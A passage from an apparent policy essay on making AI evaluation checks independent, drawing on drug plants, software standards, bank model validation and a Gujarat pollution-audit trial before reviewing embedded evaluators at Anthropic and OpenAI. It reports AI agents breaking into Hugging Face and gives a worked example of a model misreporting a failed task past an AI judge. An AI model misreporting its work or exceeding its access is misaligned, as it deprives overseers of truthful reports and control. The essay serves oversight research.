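FDA's *Inspection Observations* notes that its spreadsheets leave out forms that investigators prepare by hand. Each citation also reflects an investigator's judgement. FDA uses a risk model to decide which sites to inspect first, so the inspected plants aren't a random sample. The number of drug quality inspections also fell from more than 1,300 in 2019 to 989 in fiscal year 2024, according to FDA Law Blog's *Somewhere in Time*.

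Even a perfect count of citations would not show how much harm quality units prevent, because it would count only their failures. Suppose one plant's quality unit rejects five contaminated batches in a year, and an investigator cites it once for an out-of-date procedure. Another plant's unit keeps perfect paperwork and receives no citations, but it releases every batch, including two bad ones that nobody has noticed.

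To estimate the harm prevented, a researcher would need to know which batches the quality units rejected, what those batches would have done to patients, and whether production staff would have caught any of them without the unit. Companies keep most records of rejected batches private. US law also requires drug plants to have a quality unit, so researchers can't compare them with legally operating US plants that lack one.

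### A quality unit that couldn't fix the plant

During the Covid pandemic, Emergent BioSolutions made vaccine ingredients for Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca at its Bayview plant in Baltimore. The plant had a quality department, and its customers had their own quality staff. *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), a report by the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, describes what went wrong at the plant.

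FDA inspected Emergent's Bayview plant in April 2020 and told the company in June that it did not consider the plant ready for commercial production. That month, Emergent's head of manufacturing wrote to a colleague that he had been warning senior executives about the company's quality systems for years. In July, he assured AstraZeneca that Bayview had appropriate quality systems. Emergent started commercial production in late July, before fixing all the problems.

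Before an FDA visit in September 2020, the plant's own head of quality also saw the danger and circulated a document with the warning "Our risk is high!" By the end of November, Emergent had aborted or rejected seven AstraZeneca batches because of microbial contamination. AstraZeneca sent a team to help and concluded that poor cleaning was part of the cause.

In February 2021, about an hour before FDA inspectors began a tour, employees removed the yellow tags that marked two containers of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine ingredient as having a possible quality problem. They put the tags back that evening. An outside consultant objected in writing that the tags were removed to avoid drawing FDA's attention. Several senior people knew about the removal, including the plant's senior director of quality and its quality assurance manager.

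The next month, Johnson & Johnson tested a batch that Emergent had made in February and got an abnormal result. Further testing showed that AstraZeneca's vaccine had contaminated the batch.

The quality unit's staff could see the problems and warn about them, but they seem to have been unable to get the company to fix the cleaning, training and layout that caused them. The job of senior director of quality at Bayview also changed hands twice between August 2020 and April 2021, and a Johnson & Johnson representative said the turnover made it hard to build a working relationship. The investigators do not describe a manager releasing a batch that the unit had rejected.

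The customers' checks were only partly effective. In November 2020, Johnson & Johnson's director of pharmaceutical regulatory compliance raised concerns about Emergent's limited experience, but the company's executives went ahead. In early February, Emergent repeatedly turned down requests from Johnson & Johnson's quality staff to visit before the FDA did. But Johnson & Johnson could still test the product, and it found the contamination that way.

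By May 2022, the failures had led to the destruction of about 390 million doses, including 60 million that expired in quarantine and 90 million from batches that Emergent made after the plant reopened. In August, the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis (2022) reported another 135 million, bringing the total to 525 million. None of the finished doses released from the plant came from the compromised batches, according to an ABC News report carried by the Ohio broadcaster WHIO.

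The final checks therefore seem to have protected patients, though at enormous cost. An AI lab could end up in a similar position if its checker could reject evaluation results but couldn't make anyone repair the harness, because the lab would go on producing false figures even if the checker kept them out of release decisions.

This is one case, and it became well known because it went badly. Democratic staff wrote the report and had a political interest in criticising a contract the Trump administration had awarded. Emergent said it had been open with FDA, Congress and its partners. Still, much of the account rests on the companies' own emails and on what their representatives told investigators.

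### Spacecraft and other safety-critical software

Software engineers define independence more precisely than drug regulators do. IEEE 1012, a standard from an international engineering association, covers verification and validation, or checking that a system meets its specification and does what its users need. It divides a checker's independence into technical, managerial and financial independence.

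Technical independence means the checkers form their own understanding of the problem instead of adopting the developers'. They should preferably use their own tools, and should test any they share with the developers, because a faulty shared tool could hide the same error from both groups. Managerial independence means the checkers belong to a separate organisation, choose what to examine, and can report their findings without the developers' approval. Financial independence means the developers don't control the checkers' budget. Otherwise, developers who were running late could spend the checking money on more programmers.

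A checker can have one kind of independence without the others. A consultant paid from an outside budget who only reruns an AI lab's own tests is financially but not technically independent. An engineer who writes new tests from the harness's specification but has the same boss as the builder is technically but not managerially independent. The standard also includes weaker arrangements, such as checks by the developer's own staff, preferably people who did not work directly on the system.

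NASA has had a programme for independent verification and validation since 1993. It grew out of reviews that followed the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and its analysts examine the software of NASA's most critical missions while the developers are still working on it. Checking at this stage helps because programmers can correct a misunderstood requirement much more easily before they write code that depends on it.

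The number of faults such a team reports is a poor measure of its value, because the developers would have found some of them in later testing. Having both groups examine the same software separately and comparing their lists is more informative.

Suppose the developers find 60 faults and the independent team finds 50, with 30 on both lists. The independent team found half of the developers' faults. If it also found about half of the faults the developers missed, its 50 faults are about half of the total, so there are about 100 in all. The two groups together found 80, including 20 that only the independent team found, so about 20 remain.

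The estimate is too optimistic if both groups tend to miss the same faults. If neither group tests capital letters, for example, faults involving them will appear on neither list, and the true total will be higher than 100. An AI lab could use this comparison to measure what a separate checker contributes, but the result would be least reliable for the faults that technical independence is supposed to catch.

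### Banks and their models

Banks use statistical models to estimate, for example, which borrowers are likely to default. In April 2011, two bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued joint guidance on these models. The Federal Reserve called it SR 11-7. Its central idea was "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people who are objective, know enough to find a model's weaknesses, and have enough influence to get them fixed.

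Under this guidance, the people validating a model were generally not supposed to be its developers or users, or to have a stake in the outcome. The regulators let developers do some of the validation work if an independent person critically reviewed it. They also recognised that separate reporting lines were not enough, and that pay and company culture affected whether reviewers would challenge a model.

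Suppose a bank's model predicts that 2% of its borrowers will default. The developer tested it on ten years of loans, and the predictions matched what happened. A validator notices that those years do not include a recession and asks for a test on older loans. In that test, the model predicts a 3% default rate, but 9% of the borrowers defaulted. This challenge is effective only if the validator can stop the bank from using the model until someone fixes it, even if the developer's boss wants to carry on.

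On April 17, 2026, US regulators replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk management. Banks and their service providers had relied on it heavily, according to *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), an article by the law firm Orrick. The new guidance still covers validation, monitoring, and clear roles and responsibilities. But it sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from it, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC bulletin announcing the change. The regulators expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

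The new guidance also excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks. The regulators describe both as novel and rapidly evolving, and plan to ask for public comments on how banks use them. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that this leaves bankers to work out many of the problems themselves.

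The banks' definition of a model also excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. The imaginary company's scoring code, which compares two strings, would probably be exempt for that reason if a bank used it. That code turned 60% into 4%, so an AI lab that copied the banks' definition would miss some of the parts that most need checking.

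The results of the 2011 guidance are hard to judge. The OCC attributes the revision to supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling, but its bulletin contains no figures on how many faulty models validators caught or how much money they saved. Banks also don't normally publish their validation reports.

Bank supervisors adopted the guidance at different times, which suggests one way to study its effects. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which supervises a different group of banks, did not adopt it until June 2017. A researcher with access to confidential records could compare the forecasting errors of similar banks under different supervisors during the six years before that. The comparison would be imperfect, because some banks may have adopted the practices before they had to, and other banking rules changed over the same period.

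### The pollution audits in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could cause serious pollution have had to submit yearly environmental audits since 1996. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment, begun in 2009, in which the researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement on 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat.

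They randomly put about half of the factories under the new arrangement for two years and left the others under the old one. The new arrangement made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, so it could not shop for a lenient one.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per factory in the first year, whatever they reported.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
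- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

The flat fee was high enough to pay for the work. Factories under the old arrangement reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, less than the usual cost of taking and analysing all the samples. Many auditors had evidently been selling reports without taking complete measurements.

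Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at a sample of the factories under the old arrangement. Auditors had reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the repeat checks found that 59% did. Auditors had placed 73% of the factories between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the repeat checks found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a factory was within the limit.

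The new arrangement reduced these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and under the new arrangement they were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading was within the limit. The improvement therefore did not come simply from attracting more honest auditors.

Factories in the new arrangement also polluted less than the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. A standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the measured reduction came from a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations,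 though they thought the extreme readings were genuine.

The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the worst polluters made most of the cuts. The regulator usually reserved its harshest penalties for them, threatening to close factories or cut off their utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Accurate reports probably changed factories' behaviour only where the owners had reason to fear penalties.

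Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the new arrangement cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth about $7,300, but they warned that these figures depended on strong assumptions. They measured the effects for only two years, and the people making the repeat checks might eventually have started colluding with the auditors.

The trial cannot show how much each of the four changes contributed, because every factory under the new arrangement got all four. The sample was too small to test them separately, and some might not work alone. For example, if a central fund paid the auditors but factories could still choose them, auditors would still have a reason to be lenient.

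Reported pollution at these factories fell during the first year, then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the scheme to pay auditors for accuracy began. That suggests the scheme made auditors more honest, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, so something else that changed at the start of the year could have caused the rise.

Pollution is also easier to check than a model's abilities. A second person can take another sample from the same pipe and measure it against the same established standard. The auditors and the colleges used the same technology and procedures, so the repeat checks were good at catching invented readings but would have repeated any error in the method.

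### Which kinds of independence have the best evidence?

The package from Gujarat is the best-supported arrangement, and the only one in the four fields discussed here with support from a randomised trial. Under it, the people being checked neither choose nor pay the checker, and someone else repeats part of the checker's work without warning. This addresses the conflict of interest, but the trial did not test whether an outsider notices honest mistakes that a builder misses.

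Paying checkers for accuracy has somewhat better evidence than the other parts of the package, because of the jump in the second year. The evidence for repeat checks alone is more tentative. Auditors at factories under the old arrangement became more accurate after one of their clients received a repeat check, presumably because they realised it could happen again.

Some evidence also supports separating checkers within a single company, an arrangement closer to a drug plant's quality unit. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study of a credit rating agency by Griffin and Tang, who found that an internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than the agency's business-oriented ratings team. The gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. But the teams may have differed in other ways, such as experience or information, so the study doesn't prove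 that independence made the surveillance team more accurate.

The evidence for the power to reject batches is weaker. At Bayview, rejection and testing kept bad batches from reaching patients, but we can't tell from one case how often a quality unit is what stops them.

The case for separate reporting lines and technical independence rests more on reasoning and custom than on evidence, because the Gujarat trial tested neither. OpenAI's second review of SWE-bench Verified offers some support for technical independence, though the new reviewers' better records may explain part of their success.

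Some familiar safeguards did not prevent false reporting on their own. Before the trial, Gujarat required auditors to have technical qualifications and renew their certification every two years. It barred a firm from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification. These rules still applied at the factories under the old arrangement, where more than a quarter of the readings falsely showed compliance.

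## Can outside evaluators do the checking?

Outside evaluators can find faults in a harness if the company lets them inspect it. But none of the arrangements that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in late 2026 is known to let an outsider reject a result or hold back a model, the way a drug company's quality unit can hold back a batch.

Both companies are bringing in embedded evaluators, people from other organisations who work inside the company with access to some of its internal systems. Earlier outside testing was more distant. OpenAI says that, going back to GPT-4, outside teams applied their own methods to early versions of its models. A test like this can contradict the company's figure without explaining the difference. If an outside team tested the imaginary company's model on its own practice servers and got 60%, someone would still have to examine the company's harness to learn why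 the company had reported 4%.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for covert misbehaviour, gives another reason for evaluators to work inside AI companies. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how a company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which nobody can learn by testing the model alone.

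In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to admit embedded evaluators. Sam Altman, his counterpart at OpenAI, promised them "employee-like access".

### What the evaluators may see and publish

Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for outside evaluators, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Those in the third have similar publication rights and access close to an employee's.

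In October, METR was the only evaluator in the third tier. Six of its staff have office space and company hardware at Anthropic. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company encourages its employees to share information with these evaluators as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. The evaluators can't see customer data or legally privileged documents. Anthropic also withholds details of its models' architecture because evaluators may work for other AI companies, but it says it will generally try to share those details when the stakes justify it.

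Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

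SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in Anthropic's first tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August Risk Report. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. When Anthropic announced that partnership in September, it said embedded specialists would have access "comparable to an employee's", according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*. By mid-October, Anthropic was describing every partnership except METR's as early and more limited.

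OpenAI announced its first four assessors on November 16. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms. Apollo will test four claims, including that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' controls. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for doing well. Its task includes finding failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed.

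Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help debug training runs, and its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and he seems to be right. The work may be very useful, but helping a company improve its models is different from checking its claims about them.

The fourth assessor, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, will review evaluations that OpenAI built. A company may have imposed a condition even where the table entry is "not reported".

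| Evaluator | What it examines | Access | Company approves evaluator's staff | Payment | Redaction | Publication | Power to block a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Close to that of Anthropic's risk assessors | Not reported | METR says it takes none | Narrow categories; METR can object publicly | No company veto | None announced |
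| SecureBio at Anthropic | Risk Report chapter on chemical and biological weapons | Enough for a narrow review | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Needs Anthropic's approval | None announced |
| Accenture's Faculty at Anthropic | Models' abilities, alignment and safeguards | More limited than METR's | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | More limited than METR's | None announced |
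| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models subvert controls, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models, data and employees | Not reported | Not reported | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Two reports | None announced |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one training run; a test of monitors is planned | Model versions and records from that run | Not reported | METR says it takes none | Confidential information | Allowed after redaction | None announced |
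| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Selected evaluations, models and transcripts | Yes | None; OpenAI covers computing costs | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Nothing on internal-only models | None announced |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' inner workings during training | "Deep access", without much detail | Not reported | Not reported | Confidential information | Some findings, as work progresses | None announced |

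### The Transluce pilot

Of the seven arrangements, Transluce's comes closest to a check on the harness. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December 2026, reviewing the company's alignment evaluations to learn how well they capture the behaviour they are meant to measure. These evaluations test for tendencies such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a good score in a way the designers did not intend). In a drug laboratory, such a review would be part of validating the method.

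The reviewers will see selected evaluations, many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, and safety case documents, in which OpenAI explains why it believes it is managing the risks of an activity. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and run some of their own tests on them. They can also read the models' raw chains of thought, the working text that a model produces before it answers.

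Suppose an evaluation asks a model to fix a program that can't be fixed, and a second model judges whether the first model's report admits the failure. The judge finds deception in 10 of 500 runs, so the company reports a rate of 2%. A reviewer then reads 100 of the 490 runs that the judge marked as honest. In eight of them, the report claims partial success, but the chain of thought includes the conclusion that nothing had worked. If the same is true of 8% of all 490 runs, the judge missed about 39 cases, and the true rate is nearly 10%. A reviewer who could read only the final reports might have agreed with the judge.

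This kind of check depends on seeing the right evaluations, and OpenAI decides which ones Transluce sees. Suppose a company has 40 evaluations, four of them faulty, and shows a reviewer ten. If it picks the ten at random, there is about a 70% chance that at least one of them is faulty. But a company is more likely to hand over the evaluations it has documented best, and those probably have fewer faults. Transluce can ask for more access, and it will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. That is a useful protection, but Transluce can't ask for an evaluation it doesn't know about.

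Six weeks is also short, so Transluce will probably have to check samples. When OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems, for a total of at least 828 reviews. If each review took an hour, four people would have needed about five weeks for that one benchmark.

OpenAI must approve each member of the Transluce team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. This is reasonable for people who will see unreleased models, but a company could use the same screening to keep out a reviewer known to be harsh. Transluce promises to report when requests for access are refused, but doesn't promise to report when staff are refused.

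Transluce controls the text of its report, but it can't publish results on internal-only models. If its reviewers find that an evaluation misses deception in an unreleased model, they can tell the public only if they can also demonstrate the same fault using a released one. OpenAI can also ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can disclose when these restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

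The complete report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This may be the most valuable term in the agreement, because OpenAI has said the committee can delay a launch. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee. But the announced terms don't require the committee to act on the report, or OpenAI to stop using an evaluation that Transluce finds faulty. The findings will also arrive after the evaluations have been in use for some time. OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

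### Access, independence and the fired employees

Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Other researchers are more critical of the gap between OpenAI's programme and Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

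The messages could be important for checking a harness, because an engineer who suspects a grader is unreliable may mention it to a colleague in a chat long before anyone puts it in a safety case. Interviews could bring out the same information, but Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, the staff have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

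Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. The rule keeps gossip out of the report, but it also prevents an employee OpenAI hasn't approved from discussing a broken grader with Apollo in confidence.

OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, says the assessors get deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking safety claims. The lack of standards is a fair reason to start cautiously, but Altman presumably knew about it when he made his promise. A reviewer checking one harness, though, would find the scoring code, answer key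 and transcripts more useful than general access to Slack.

Another complaint is that outside evaluators get too little time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers, two of them from METR, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the Hugging Face attack. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. An outside checker that relies on AI agents therefore has its own harness, which somebody should also check.

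Mother Jones also reports that OpenAI acknowledged METR's new assessment will be narrower than the one METR proposed in October. The magazine disclosed in the article that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

OpenAI had also fired three safety employees, who later said they feared the company was retreating from embedded evaluation. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Boise State Public Radio reports that he called Altman's September promise "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". His role doesn't show why OpenAI fired him, but employees who saw the evaluators' contact lose his job may be more careful about what they tell the next evaluators, whatever the reason.

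In Anthropic's case, the main worry is its choice of Accenture as an evaluator. In December 2025, the two companies had announced a joint business group to help other firms adopt Claude, and Accenture planned to train about 30,000 of its staff on the model. A report that Claude is dangerous could therefore hurt Accenture's sales. According to Clubic, Anthropic wants its evaluators to have no shares in the company and no financial or operational dependence on it. A large business partner seems unlikely to fully meet those conditions.

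Anthropic presents Accenture's experience with businesses and governments as an advantage. It also says the partnership isn't exclusive and that it expects AI companies to use several evaluators. Using several would limit the damage from a lenient one, provided another examined the same evaluations. If Accenture reviews the cyber tests and SecureBio reviews the biology tests, no second evaluator is checking Accenture's work.

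Transluce avoids part of this problem by taking no fee from OpenAI. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit led by Miles Brundage, also took no payment for an audit of Google DeepMind, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies but accepts free use of their models. Working without a fee removes one reason to please the company, but the evaluator must find money elsewhere, and donations may not pay for regular checks of every important harness. Brundage has suggested that the industry could pay into a common fund. This would be closer to the central fund that paid auditors in the Gujarat trial, but AI companies still choose their evaluators, which the factories in the trial did not.

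### What the standards, laws and pledges require

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI assurance levels for comparing audits. Higher levels provide more confidence. The lowest, AAL-1, covers audits of particular systems over a limited time. The highest, AAL-4, involves continuous verification that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors. They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

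The Transluce pilot looks closest to AAL-1, because it lasts six weeks and relies on material that OpenAI selects. METR's work at Anthropic is probably deeper. But a reader can't tell from an audit's level whether the auditors inspected the harness. An auditor who searched only for hidden documents and false statements would miss the imaginary company's honest mistake, because finding it requires testing the scoring code.

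OpenAI's principles for outside assessors come closer to requiring this. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), they define a safety claim as a specific assertion that evidence can test. Assessors should ask whether the evidence for a safety case is sound and whether staff followed its conditions. An assessor could reasonably use the first question to demand the scoring code behind a figure. But OpenAI wrote these principles for work at OpenAI, and each assessor still has to negotiate access.

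Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a broader pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in September, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). OpenAI describes its own commitment as "independent assessments of our safety controls" and counts the November programme towards it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

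A safety control is usually something that prevents harm, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests. An auditor could test the filter thoroughly without looking at the evaluation the company relied on when it decided that a weak filter was enough. The accord would cover the evaluation harness only if the companies and their auditors also counted evaluations as safety controls.

Illinois goes further than the accord because its law, SB 315, requires annual outside audits from 2028. Whether these audits cover the harness depends on what the auditor has to check. If the auditor compares a company's conduct with its written safety policy, a broken grader can go undetected, as it could in the procedural review that Anthropic commissions. If the auditor has to test the evidence in the company's safety reports, the audit includes the grader. An annual audit may also come months after the company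 has relied on a false figure to release a model.

The 2025 version of California's SB 813 proposed that the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would get some protection in lawsuits. The bill let each organisation propose its own approach, so a certifier could require a validated harness but wouldn't have to. Developers could choose a lenient certifier, as factories in Gujarat could choose a lenient auditor before the audit trial there.

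The 2025 version of AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state before carrying out audits that state law demands, and would give people a way to report auditors' misconduct. That might discourage dishonest audits, but it wouldn't ensure that anyone checks the harness, because an honest auditor can follow all the rules without ever testing a grader.

The state can also act after something has gone wrong. In November, California sued OpenAI, and Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over evaluation records that no embedded evaluator was allowed to see, but by then it is too late to reject the evaluation result.

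### Publishing a fault and rejecting a result

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions about frontier AI. The power to reject gives an internal unit that influence, as long as managers respect its rejections.

Suppose the imaginary company plans to launch its model on Friday, and a checker finds the broken scoring code on Wednesday. An inside unit can reject the 4% figure that afternoon. The company then has no valid result, so its own rules require it to postpone the launch until the engineer has fixed the code and regraded the answers. An outside reviewer who finds the same fault can tell the company, which may well fix it, since nobody there wanted a broken scorer. But if the managers decide to launch anyway, the reviewer can only publish a report, which may come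 out weeks later.

The inside unit can also act before the run, by refusing to approve the harness until someone has tried all 50 correct strings. It can do this for every evaluation, including small ones that outsiders will never hear about. An embedded evaluator could give the same advice if it arrived early enough, but Transluce will mostly be reviewing evaluations that OpenAI already uses.

An outside reviewer has a different advantage, because managers can't suppress its findings. If they overrule the internal unit, its staff can complain to the board but may have no right to tell the public. METR can publish its view of Anthropic's practices without the company's permission. A reviewer who works with several companies can also notice when one accepts a method the others have abandoned.

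Publishing a review can lead to corrections even if the reviewer has no power to reject the report. METR criticised the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report, then published a second version of its review that took account of changes Anthropic planned to make. METR said it expected Anthropic to update the public report, and that it would review the report again if other changes materially affected its opinion. Anthropic had a strong reason to respond because readers could compare its report with the criticism, which they couldn't have done if the criticism had been in an internal memo.

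Constantin reports that OpenAI's principles give companies time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. This delay is sensible for a security hole, because early publication would help attackers, but it is less justified for a broken grader. The company should repair the code, but readers also need to know which earlier results the grader affected and whether anyone relied on them for a release.

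An outside reviewer could make an inside unit harder to ignore by checking what the company did with each result the unit rejected. The reviewer wouldn't need to understand every harness to notice that the company had used a rejected result. The reviewer would need access to the unit's records and the right to publish that managers had overruled the unit, even if the company redacted the technical details.

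## What separation could a large lab, a small lab or a safety institute put in place?

An AI organisation has at least four ways to separate the people who build an evaluation from the people who check it. From least to most expensive, it can name a reviewer from another team, exchange reviewers with another organisation, set up a permanent checking unit, or support that unit with internal auditors who report to the board.

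In each case, the checker decides whether anyone may rely on a result, and managers still decide what to do about the model. The staff numbers and delays in the table are rough estimates for a harness with about 100 tasks.

| Design | Staff | Powers | Reports to | Delay | Likely way of failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named reviewer | One colleague, part-time | Can refuse to sign, but managers can easily overrule | An executive outside the builder's team, if there is one | Three weeks for a new harness, one week per result, longer if the reviewer is busy | The reviewer is too polite or has no time |
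| Exchanged reviewers | One or two visitors per harness | Whatever the two organisations agree in writing | The host's leaders and the visitor's own employer | The same, plus two to four weeks to arrange access | The host shows too little, or both sides go easy on each other |
| Standing unit | Three to five people in a large lab | Approves protocols, reviews records, rejects results | An executive who does not run research or products | Three weeks for a new harness, one week per result | Executives overrule it or leave it short of staff |
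| Standing unit with internal audit | The same, plus a head of audit and hired specialists | The unit keeps its powers, and auditors examine its work | The unit reports to an executive, the auditors to the board | Usually no extra delay, because audits run separately | Auditors check only the paperwork |

### A named reviewer from another team

The cheapest design needs no new staff. Before work on an evaluation starts, the head of another team names someone to check it, because the evaluation's builders would probably pick someone lenient. The company also adopts a written rule that nobody may use the result in a release decision without the reviewer's signature.

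Suppose a biology specialist has to check a hacking harness. She reads the description of what the harness should measure and writes her own tests before looking at the builder's. Even without knowing how to break into a server, she can run every correct answer through the scoring code and check whether the test machines can reach an outside website. She can't judge whether the tasks are realistic, and she should say so in her signed statement.

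Even very small teams can usually have one person do the work and another check it. The FDA lets one person both make and check drugs only in very limited circumstances. Even then, an FDA official quoted in *Manufacturing Quality-Systems Guidance Spurs Improvement* (Bush, 2006) encouraged companies to have more than one person.

This design will probably fail because the reviewer is too polite and short of time. She has her own deadlines, gets little credit for finding other people's mistakes, and may need the same builder to review her harness next month. If she and the builder share a manager who wants to launch on Friday, she has nobody else to turn to. The company can help by counting reviews as part of her job and letting her take disagreements to an executive outside both teams.

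### Reviewers exchanged between organisations

Two organisations can lend each other reviewers, which brings in people with different habits and training. With three organisations, A can check B, B can check C, and C can check A, so nobody reviews the people who will soon review them.

The visitor needs the scoring code, the answer key and the transcripts, which the host may not want a competitor to see. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to limit the risk of sharing them. The host can put the material in a clean room, a set of computers with no outside network connection. Visitors can't copy text or capture the screen there, and the host logs everything they do. The host can also limit how long visitors have access and how many queries they send to a model. Apollo Research worked under similar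 limits when it read the private reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models.

Some hosts may prefer to share only documents. Gomez and colleagues give the example of METR, which used only documents to review how OpenAI tested whether someone could retrain its gpt-oss-120b model to be dangerous. A reviewer can notice a missing step from documents, but can't discover that a scorer mishandles capital letters.

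A reviewer visiting from another organisation can reject a result only if the host has agreed to this in writing. Even then, rival companies may show each other as little as possible. The visitor may also share some of the host's blind spots, especially if both organisations build their evaluation harnesses with the same toolkit. The visitor should therefore bring separate tools, the preferred option in IEEE 1012.

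### A standing unit that can reject results

A permanent unit makes checking somebody's main job. The unit approves each protocol before the run, reviews the records afterwards, and can reject the result. It also keeps a register of the harness versions it has approved, because an approval should lapse when someone changes the scoring code.

The head of the unit should not report to the executives who want to release the model. Commitment 8 of the EU's Code of Practice contains a useful rule for this. The Code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Its safety chapter covers only the most advanced models. Commitment 8 divides responsibility for the most serious risks into four parts, according to the online text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*:

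- **Oversight** belongs to a committee of the board or a similar independent body.
- **Ownership** belongs to the executives who run research or products.
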